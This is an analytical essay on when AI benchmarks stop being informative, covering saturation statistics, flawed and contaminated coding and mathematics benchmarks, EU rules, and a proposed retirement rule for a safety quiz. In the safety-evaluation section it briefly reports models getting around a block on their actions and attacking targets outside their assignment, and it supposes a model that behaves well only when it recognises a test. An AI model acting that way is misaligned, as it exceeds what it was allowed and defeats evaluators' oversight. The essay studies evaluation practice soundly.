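Sometimes the task an evaluation tests stops mattering. San Joaquin and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find one fact hidden in a very long text. People who use AI to search documents usually need it to find several facts and reason about them, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of how well a model does that work.

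Finally, even an accurate benchmark, like an accurate medical test, has no value if no decision depends on the result. For example, if a company will buy the cheapest model that scores above 90%, the scores can't affect the purchase once every candidate scores above 95%.

A benchmark that is useless for comparing the best models may still be informative about others. A company choosing between small, cheap models that score 60% and 75% can learn from a benchmark that the leading models saturated years ago.

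### Why one point means little near the ceiling

Suppose two models take a benchmark of 500 questions, and one scores 96% (480 correct) and the other 97% (485 correct). The standard error of the difference shows how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the benchmark had used other questions of the same kind. Treating the two results as independent samples, it is

SE = √[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 500] = 0.0116

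or about 1.2 percentage points. The one-point lead is smaller than that, whereas the usual standard for a statistically significant difference is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.3 points. By the sample-size formula for clinical trials, a benchmark would need about 5,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at this level.

This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because both models answer the same questions. Researchers can therefore compare them using only the questions that exactly one model got right. In the best case for the leader, there are five such questions and it got all of them right. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time, so even this result just misses the usual 5% standard. If the leader instead got ten of fifteen such questions right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about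 30% of the time.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew their candidates from highly cited papers and from 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. For each benchmark they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

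S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index S is 1 when the top five models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues rated saturation as high when the index was at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%). For 14 of those, it was at least 0.9.

The 48% depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest ones to dominate the results, so they divided by the square root of the number of questions instead of by the number itself. If the best and fifth-best scores on a 500-question benchmark are 97% and 96%, this method gives a saturation index of 0.97, which counts as very high. The ordinary standard error gives 0.48, which counts as moderate.

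When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks ranked in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five. The ordinary formula always gives a lower index when the scores differ, so fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably have counted as saturated. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

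The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. If the top five models all scored about 30%, the benchmark would count as saturated even though the models were failing most of it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a better kind of model appears.

They also examined which features of a benchmark went with saturation:

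| Feature | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five years old |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
| Questions chosen or written by experts | Less saturated than others of similar age |
| Several languages | Less saturated, but also newer |
| Private test questions | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice or open-ended answers | No clear difference |
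| Questions built from templates | No clear difference |
| Citations and use in developers' reports | No clear link after allowing for age |

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors. But the difference by age was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show whether keeping questions private helps.

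Having experts write the questions may not protect a benchmark for long either. The study cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one example of an expert-made benchmark that had lasted. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a new model, reported scores between 97.5% and 98.5% for five models on the original version, ARC-AGI-1.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and kept 500.

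OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently.

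They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Many of the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests covered features that nobody had asked the model to add.

OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

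Some models seemed to know more about the tasks than they had been told. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it referred to details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. This shows that they had seen some of the material in training, but not how many points each model gained from it.

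Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two problems can partly cancel out and leave a score that looks reasonable. They also compound each other, because when a hidden test requires an arbitrary name, a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass than one that only writes good code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, a model that scores 80% must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that incomplete fixes can pass, so the faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

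SWE-bench Verified is still available, but its status has changed. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, described SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list" when they release a model. By September, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra included no SWE-bench Verified scores for its own models or its competitors'.

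The research organisation Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified, and it updated its version of the benchmark in March 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI gave it up. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had begun to review the quality of AI benchmarks in general. As a result, Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed" beside the scores, although Epoch had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems had errors.

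### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to stay difficult for longer than earlier mathematics benchmarks. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems, most written by professors and postdoctoral researchers who each spent weeks on the work. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, Epoch declared it saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

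Scores were noisy from the start, because Tier 4 had only 50 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of the model GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 private problems (13%), and together solved eight different problems.

Many of the problems also had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found two faulty problems that had affected earlier scores. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. For 11 months, Epoch had been ranking models with a set in which 38% of the problems needed correction or removal.

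Contamination was another concern, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. A model that had learned those solutions should do better on them than on the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an OpenAI model instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that access helped.

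In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which is 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. They included the one problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to the intended one.

When scores are near the maximum, models are hard to rank because the test has so few problems. OpenAI's launch table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, or 36 of 41 problems. Astra's lead of almost 10 points is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the results as independent, which is fairly weak evidence that Astra is better at such problems. But saturation here mostly reflects real progress, since by then AI had also begun to solve problems that mathematicians had not solved.

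Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a mathematics benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, for which a model must write a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none. These results don't show which of the four is best, so a benchmark that is too hard fails to separate models in the same way as one that is too easy. This benchmark will also become contaminated as people publish solutions, so Epoch plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

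### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

The creators of a benchmark can also revise it before it saturates. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of expert questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the project and invited specialists to submit questions. According to Scale AI, the models of the time answered fewer than 10% correctly. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, so the exam still separated leading models.

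Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Its *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The company says that in the current index, half of these questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and together they make up 10% of a model's total score.

Better questions should make the scores more meaningful, but the new scores can't be compared directly with older ones, because a model that scores 65% on HLE-Diamond is not necessarily as good as one that scored 65% on the original exam. The new set is also still fairly limited in how well it can distinguish models with similar scores. For two models near 65%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so a gap of less than about four points could easily be luck.

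### Safety evaluations that reach the limit

Benchmarks that developers use to judge whether a model is dangerous can also saturate. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI was concerned that the models had already encountered the older vulnerabilities, so it built a new version from ones discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. Astra's score was about 27% higher than its predecessor's on the old version and about seven times as high on the new one. The new tasks may be harder, but the old benchmark could not have shown the size of the improvement because Astra had already reached the maximum score.

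This matters because OpenAI bases decisions about safeguards on how capable a model is. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety policy, and used expert assessments as well as benchmarks to find out how far the model's abilities went. ExploitBench can't show whether the next model is more dangerous than Astra.

Misbehaviour rates can fall so low that a test has little or no room to show further improvement. In one OpenAI evaluation, Astra never tried to get around a block on its actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 0.29% of cases. In another, which tempted models to attack targets outside their assignment, the rate fell from 48.2% to zero.

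A later model can't improve on zero failures, but these tests are more worth keeping than a saturated test of ability. If a new model did misbehave, finding out before release could change the developer's decision to release it. A zero is more reassuring when it comes from more attempts. After 300 attempts with no failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

### Why worn-out benchmarks persist

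The best-documented reason for keeping such evaluations is that people want to compare new scores with old ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its index because models had saturated the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company acknowledged having "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable while developers were launching major models. The delay lasted months at most, since the company had already upgraded three evaluations and removed another in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

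OpenAI's launch table for Astra still included GPQA Diamond. The six models listed scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the gap between the best and worst scores is only about 1.5 standard errors.

Marketing probably contributes, because a near-perfect score is good publicity even if it no longer helps anyone choose between models. OpenAI's announcement presents the fact that Astra "saturates" three benchmarks as an achievement. This shows that a company can use such scores for publicity, but not that it keeps benchmarks for that reason. The same table includes results unflattering to OpenAI, such as Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam, almost eight points below Claude Fable 5.1's.

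San Joaquin and colleagues argue that commercial incentives are a major reason uninformative benchmarks stay in use. A developer has little reason to abandon a benchmark on which its model leads, and changing benchmarks can undermine earlier claims and complicate public messages. They add that a benchmark's creators may defend it to protect their reputations and past work. In a review of about 100 studies, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Fernandez-Llorca (2025) also blames misaligned incentives and commercial competition. San Joaquin and colleagues cite this review for several of these claims, so the two works are not independent.

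These explanations are plausible but rest mostly on argument rather than measurement. OpenAI is a counterexample to the explanation about reputation, since it publicly gave up a benchmark it had helped create and then retracted its advice about the replacement. Akhtar and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports and how saturated it was. One would expect a positive correlation if developers strongly preferred benchmarks with flattering, bunched scores, and a negative one if they dropped saturated benchmarks quickly. But the reports went back to 2022, so many of the benchmarks may have become saturated only after developers reported them.

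Peer reviewers may also expect results on familiar benchmarks. A researcher who leaves out a well-known benchmark risks having to explain why, much as a surgeon's staff may find it easier to order an electrocardiogram than to defend leaving it out. Finding out how common this expectation is among reviewers would require a survey of authors and reviewers or a study of published reviews.

Some developers may keep an old benchmark because they don't have a trustworthy replacement. Good questions are expensive to write and check. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified and still missed dozens of faults, and anyone who followed OpenAI's advice to switch to SWE-Bench Pro got another faulty benchmark. A developer can reasonably wait for better evidence about the new test, provided it stops treating small score differences on the old one as meaningful.

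## How an uninformative AI evaluation could be retired

The simplest way to retire an uninformative benchmark is to deprecate it, which means publishing a notice that people should stop using it, or one version of it, for current models. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified. Such notices are not binding, just as Choosing Wisely lists are not binding on doctors. Researchers have therefore proposed fuller procedures, first for datasets and then for benchmarks.

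### Proposals for datasets and benchmarks

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examines six datasets that their creators had wholly or partly withdrawn, mostly over privacy or offensive content. Only the creators of Tiny Images told researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, in 2019 and did not explain why on its website. Within two months somebody had uploaded it to a file-sharing site, and researchers went on to use the data hundreds of times in published papers.

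The bleeding time test ended in a hospital as soon as the staff stopped performing it, but anyone with a copy of a public benchmark can keep running it. If the questions are private, the benchmark's owner can refuse to score new models.

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report that gives the reasons for withdrawing a dataset, a plan for carrying out the withdrawal, a timeline, a way to appeal and rules for later access. Conferences would also require authors to confirm that they had not used deprecated data. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, and a central repository would record its status. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests attaching the report to that identifier, so that anyone who follows an old reference finds the warning. This would help researchers who don't know about a withdrawal, but only the conference check would put much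 pressure on those who know and keep using the dataset.

San Joaquin and colleagues adapted these ideas to benchmarks and list seven grounds for deprecation:

| Ground | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Saturation | The leading models all score near the maximum |
| Contamination | The answers are in the models' training data |
| Statistical bias | 95% of the cases are harmless, so a model can score 95% by calling everything harmless |
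| Many wrong answers | The key is wrong for a large share of the questions |
| Obsolete task | A test of reasoning asks models to form words from jumbled letters |
| Invalid assumptions | The test involves finding one fact, but users need several |
| Changes in meaning | A word or label no longer means what it did when the creators chose it |

None of these grounds directly concerns whether a decision depends on the result, which is the main question about a medical test. San Joaquin and colleagues also set no numerical limits, so two people could apply the list to the same benchmark and disagree.

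The proposed procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the benchmark's creators review the evidence and consult its users. They then write a report with their reasons, a timetable, an alternative and advice on how to interpret old scores. Finally, they announce the decision where they first published the benchmark and contact important users directly. Deprecation can be full or partial. In a partial deprecation, the creators repair the benchmark or drop the faulty questions.

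A government body or industry panel can also deprecate a benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a university group that built a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals but has run out of money to maintain it. A government safety institute asks the group to deprecate the test, gets no answer within a fixed period, and then deprecates it itself. In a more urgent version, the institute deprecates the test first. The group appeals and corrects the test, and the institute then directs people to the new version.

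One of their sample reports shows how hard it is to recommend a replacement. The report describes a hypothetical partial deprecation of the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and recommends switching to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified three months after that date because of its faults.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those that could cause large-scale harm). Benchmark results can help the European Commission decide which models belong in this group, as Vanschoren (2025) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. The Act doesn't name any benchmarks.

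Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the Act began in August 2026. The code's safety chapter mentions types of evaluation, such as question sets and studies of how much a model helps people, but no particular benchmarks. Under this chapter, evaluations should be "at least state-of-the-art", meaning at the forefront of research and beyond best practice.

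This wording makes retirement easier because a benchmark can stop being state of the art without anyone amending the rules. Congress named the prostate blood test in Medicare law, so removing it would require amending the law.

The Code of Practice has no procedure for removing a benchmark, but some of its rules could have that effect. A company must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case that a model's risks are acceptable. It must also update its report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, if new developments seriously undermine that case, for example by making its evaluations less valid. A company that relies on a quiz could state that its case no longer holds once models score near the maximum on the quiz, but it is not required to choose that condition.

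Each company that signs the code writes its own safety framework, with measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. The code leaves the choice of tests to the company, which can quickly replace a test that is no longer informative but can also keep it because it is convenient.

Worn-out benchmarks could do the most damage through an exemption in the Code of Practice, which lets a company skip some checks, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together and can show that the largest is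 safe. Lighter checks on the smaller two seem reasonable in that case.

But if the older model already scores 100%, no later model can score higher, however dangerous it is. GPT-6 Astra has scored 100% on ExploitBench, so any successor would satisfy this condition on that benchmark. The code's other conditions should rule out some of these cases, because they require that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the company not know of differences that could materially raise the risk. Still, the company is the first to judge whether it meets those conditions.

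An official list of benchmarks that don't count would leave less room for error. San Joaquin and colleagues want the AI Office to keep such lists for dangerous abilities, and to set a deadline for companies to correct their published documents. They cite Articles 51 and 15 of the AI Act as the legal basis. Article 51 lets the Commission add to the benchmarks it uses to classify models. Article 15 seems a weak basis, since it only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

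They also suggest blocking access to models whose developers tested them on deprecated benchmarks. That goes too far, because a company that ran one bad test and ten good ones would be worse off than if it had run only the ten. The regulator would only need to ignore the bad test's result.

### Medical methods and their counterparts

Each of the main ways to reduce useless medical testing has a rough equivalent for AI evaluations:

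| Method | In medicine | For AI evaluations | Main weakness for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert advice | Choosing Wisely lists | A deprecation notice | Developers can ignore it |
| Feedback | Doctors see how their ordering compares with their peers' | Developers see how many of the benchmarks they report can't separate leading models | High scores are good publicity |
| A new default | The order form no longer includes the test | Leaderboards and standard test software drop the benchmark | Developers can still run it themselves |
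| Refusal | A payer stops paying or a laboratory stops testing | A regulator or buyer ignores the result | Useful results may go too |

Advice may work better in AI than in medicine, because only a few companies develop the leading models and they are very unlikely to miss a notice from a competitor. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reports that benchmarks widely considered saturated appear less often in recent reports on leading models, which suggests that developers drop many of them without any rule. But this finding is partly true by definition, because the comparison group was made up of benchmarks still in recent reports.

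Nobody seems to have tried giving AI developers this feedback. Hospital staff in Michigan found comparison with their peers motivating, but it could have the opposite effect on an AI developer, because a benchmark that no longer separates models may still give the developer's model an impressive score.

Some leaderboards already change the default. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 "legacy" evaluations and nine in the current index. The company replaced several of the 14, including Humanity's Last Exam, with newer versions of the same benchmarks. Developers can still advertise scores on older evaluations, as OpenAI did with GPQA Diamond.

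A leaderboard can also phase out a benchmark automatically. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a combined score in which each benchmark has the weight

w = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is how well the benchmark separates models, coverage reflects how many models have taken it, and recency reflects how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. As the leading models converge, discrimination falls towards zero and so does the weight, but the old results stay on record.

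No committee has to approve a benchmark's removal, so nobody with an interest in the benchmark can delay it. But the formula gives little weight to a good new benchmark at first, because its coverage is still low. It also gives no weight to a safety test that every model passes, because the test does not discriminate between models, even if it is still worth running.

Refusing to provide a test was the most powerful way to retire it in medicine, as with vitamin D tests in Alberta. A regulator or a large buyer of AI can similarly refuse to accept a score as evidence that a model is safe when making its own decisions, though it can't stop a company from advertising that score.

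### Testing the argument from medicine

The argument that AI needs more than deprecation notices runs as follows:

1. Doctors often keep ordering a test for years after the evidence has turned against it.
2. Advice alone seldom changes this, whereas a new order form or a refusal often does.
3. AI evaluations outlast their usefulness for similar reasons.
4. Therefore, retiring an AI evaluation will usually require a new default or a refusal.

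The first premise is well supported, for example by the tests before cataract surgery. The second is fairly strong, although testing in Australia returned to its old level after the government restricted payment. The third is the weakest. Familiarity and the wish to compare new results with old ones seem to keep some benchmarks in use, as habit and standing orders do with medical tests, but developers' incentives differ from those in medicine.

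Doctors and hospitals may earn more by doing more tests, so cutting the fee for a test could discourage its use. This has no clear counterpart in AI, where developers gain from good scores. A company may also defend a benchmark on which its model leads and criticize one on which it trails, so any deprecation notice it issues should include evidence that others can check, such as examples of faulty questions.

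AI also changes much faster than medicine. A blood test that is useless today will probably still be useless in five years, unless a new treatment makes its result worth knowing. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months. If officials took as long as doctors usually do to act on evidence, most benchmarks would stop being informative before anyone retired them. AI evaluations therefore need a fixed review date, even if nobody has complained.

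The evidence also differs, because researchers have seldom checked AI evaluations against what happens after a model's release. Almost no AI evaluation can therefore undergo a medical reversal in the strict sense. The case against a benchmark usually rests on errors or statistics instead.

A safety institute could still run a trial to test whether a benchmark result changes decisions, although the trial would not show whether the decisions improved. It could give outside reviewers the same file on a model, add the benchmark result for a randomly chosen half of them, and ask each reviewer whether the model needs more safeguards. If the result raised the share who said yes from 50% to 70%, a trial with about 90 reviewers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

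The conclusion is more convincing for evaluations required by law, contract or company policy than for those in launch announcements. Developers can drop a benchmark from an announcement whenever they like, and often do, but a required evaluation can stay in place because nobody has the job of removing it.

### A retirement rule for a hazardous-knowledge quiz

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) has an explicit rule for removing benchmarks. Once the top five models average more than 90% on a benchmark, the index drops it in the next annual cycle. For 90 days, the index is calculated with both the old and the new benchmarks, and the two series are then linked, as is done when statisticians change the goods in a price index.

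This trigger would have worked poorly for SWE-bench Verified, because models probably could not have passed 90% without inside knowledge of the tasks. A retirement rule for a safety test should start from the decision the test is meant to inform.

Suppose a government safety institute makes companies give each new model a quiz of 300 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. If a model scores at least 60%, the company must run an expensive study in which untrained people attempt laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without. The institute uses the quiz only to decide which models need the study. Vanschoren recommends a similar tiered approach, in which companies run costly safety evaluations only on models that pass a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk areas.

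When the institute introduced the quiz, the leading models scored between 35% and 75%, so the result often determined whether a company had to run the study. Now the leading models all score about 90% and go on to the study, so the quiz has no value for them. It is still useful for small models that score around 60%.

The institute could adopt this rule:

| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Whether a model needs the laboratory study |
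| Trigger | The last eight leading models, from at least three companies, all scored 66% or more |
| Repair | If reviewers find leaked questions or wrong answers, the institute corrects the quiz or removes those questions |
| Overlap | For at least six months, and until five new models have taken both tests, the quiz stays in force beside its successor |
| Scope | Leading models then stop taking the quiz, but small models continue |
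| Archive | The institute keeps the questions, answers, software and scores for at least ten years |
| Appeal | Anyone affected has 30 days to object, and three outside experts must reply within 60 days |

The trigger is 66% rather than 60% because the margin of error on 300 questions is about 5.5 points. Eight results are still not many. If each new model independently had a 30% chance of scoring below 66%, all eight would score at least 66% about 6% of the time (0.7⁸).

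Dropping the quiz by mistake would do little harm, however, because leading models would go straight to the study if the successor weren't ready. At worst, a company would run a study that its model didn't need. The institute should demand much stronger evidence if every model scores below 60%, because dropping the quiz would then also mean dropping the study, and a dangerous model could go unnoticed.

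The overlap lets the institute check the new test before relying on it. Suppose it plans to require the study for any model that scores at least 40% on the new test, and five models take both tests:

| Model | Old quiz | New test | Study found substantial help with laboratory tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 91% | 22% | No |
| B | 93% | 35% | No |
| C | 90% | 38% | Yes |
| D | 92% | 47% | Yes |
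| E | 94% | 61% | Yes |

All five models go through the study because the old quiz still counts. The institute therefore learns that Model C is dangerous even though it scored below 40% on the new test, and can lower the threshold. If the institute had switched tests on the first day, it would not have studied Model C. Five models are too few to set an exact threshold, so the lowered threshold should be well below 38%.

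The table also shows why the institute shouldn't convert old scores into new ones. Model A's new score is 0.24 times its old one and Model E's is 0.65 times, so no single factor converts between the two scales. Conversion would work better if the overlap began while the old quiz still separated the models.

The archive would let researchers recheck old decisions. Only approved researchers and investigators should see the questions, because they may be dangerous in themselves and could leak into training data. Keeping the archive for ten years would match the Code of Practice's retention period for companies' evaluation records.

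The quiz would stay in force during an appeal, so a company couldn't avoid the study by objecting. The experts could also retire only part of the quiz, for example by keeping the questions on one topic. The institute should write the retirement rule when it designs the quiz, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend. At that point, nobody knows which companies would gain from ending it.

### The case against retiring early

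The strongest reason for caution is that the next model may fail a safety test that every earlier model passed. Even if each model independently had a 14% chance of failing, 20 models would all pass about 5% of the time, so 20 passes don't show that the next model is safe.

Such a test can be worth running even if failures are very rare. If it costs $50,000 and catching a failure before release prevents $100 million of harm, it pays for itself as long as more than one model in 2,000 fails. This holds only if the test can still detect a failure. A model might recognise the test and behave well only while being tested, and evaluators would then need a different test.

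Retiring a benchmark can be a mistake, just as some medical reversals may be mistaken. The leading models may look equal only because the benchmark has too few questions, and adding more could make it useful again. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation is good news if the benchmark was valid, because it means models have mastered the task. Such a benchmark could still serve as an occasional check that newer models have not lost the ability.

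The replacement may be no better than the old test, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro. Switching tests also gives a company a chance to argue for a more lenient threshold. Both risks are reasons to audit the replacement and run it alongside the old test.

It is reasonable to keep running an old multiple-choice benchmark from time to time so that researchers can follow long-term trends, because it costs little and, unlike an unnecessary electrocardiogram, doesn't lead to further tests on a patient. Those reasons don't justify using it in safety decisions, where a meaningless pass can give false reassurance. They also don't apply to evaluations that take weeks. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and a team that spends that time on an uninformative test has less time for a better one.
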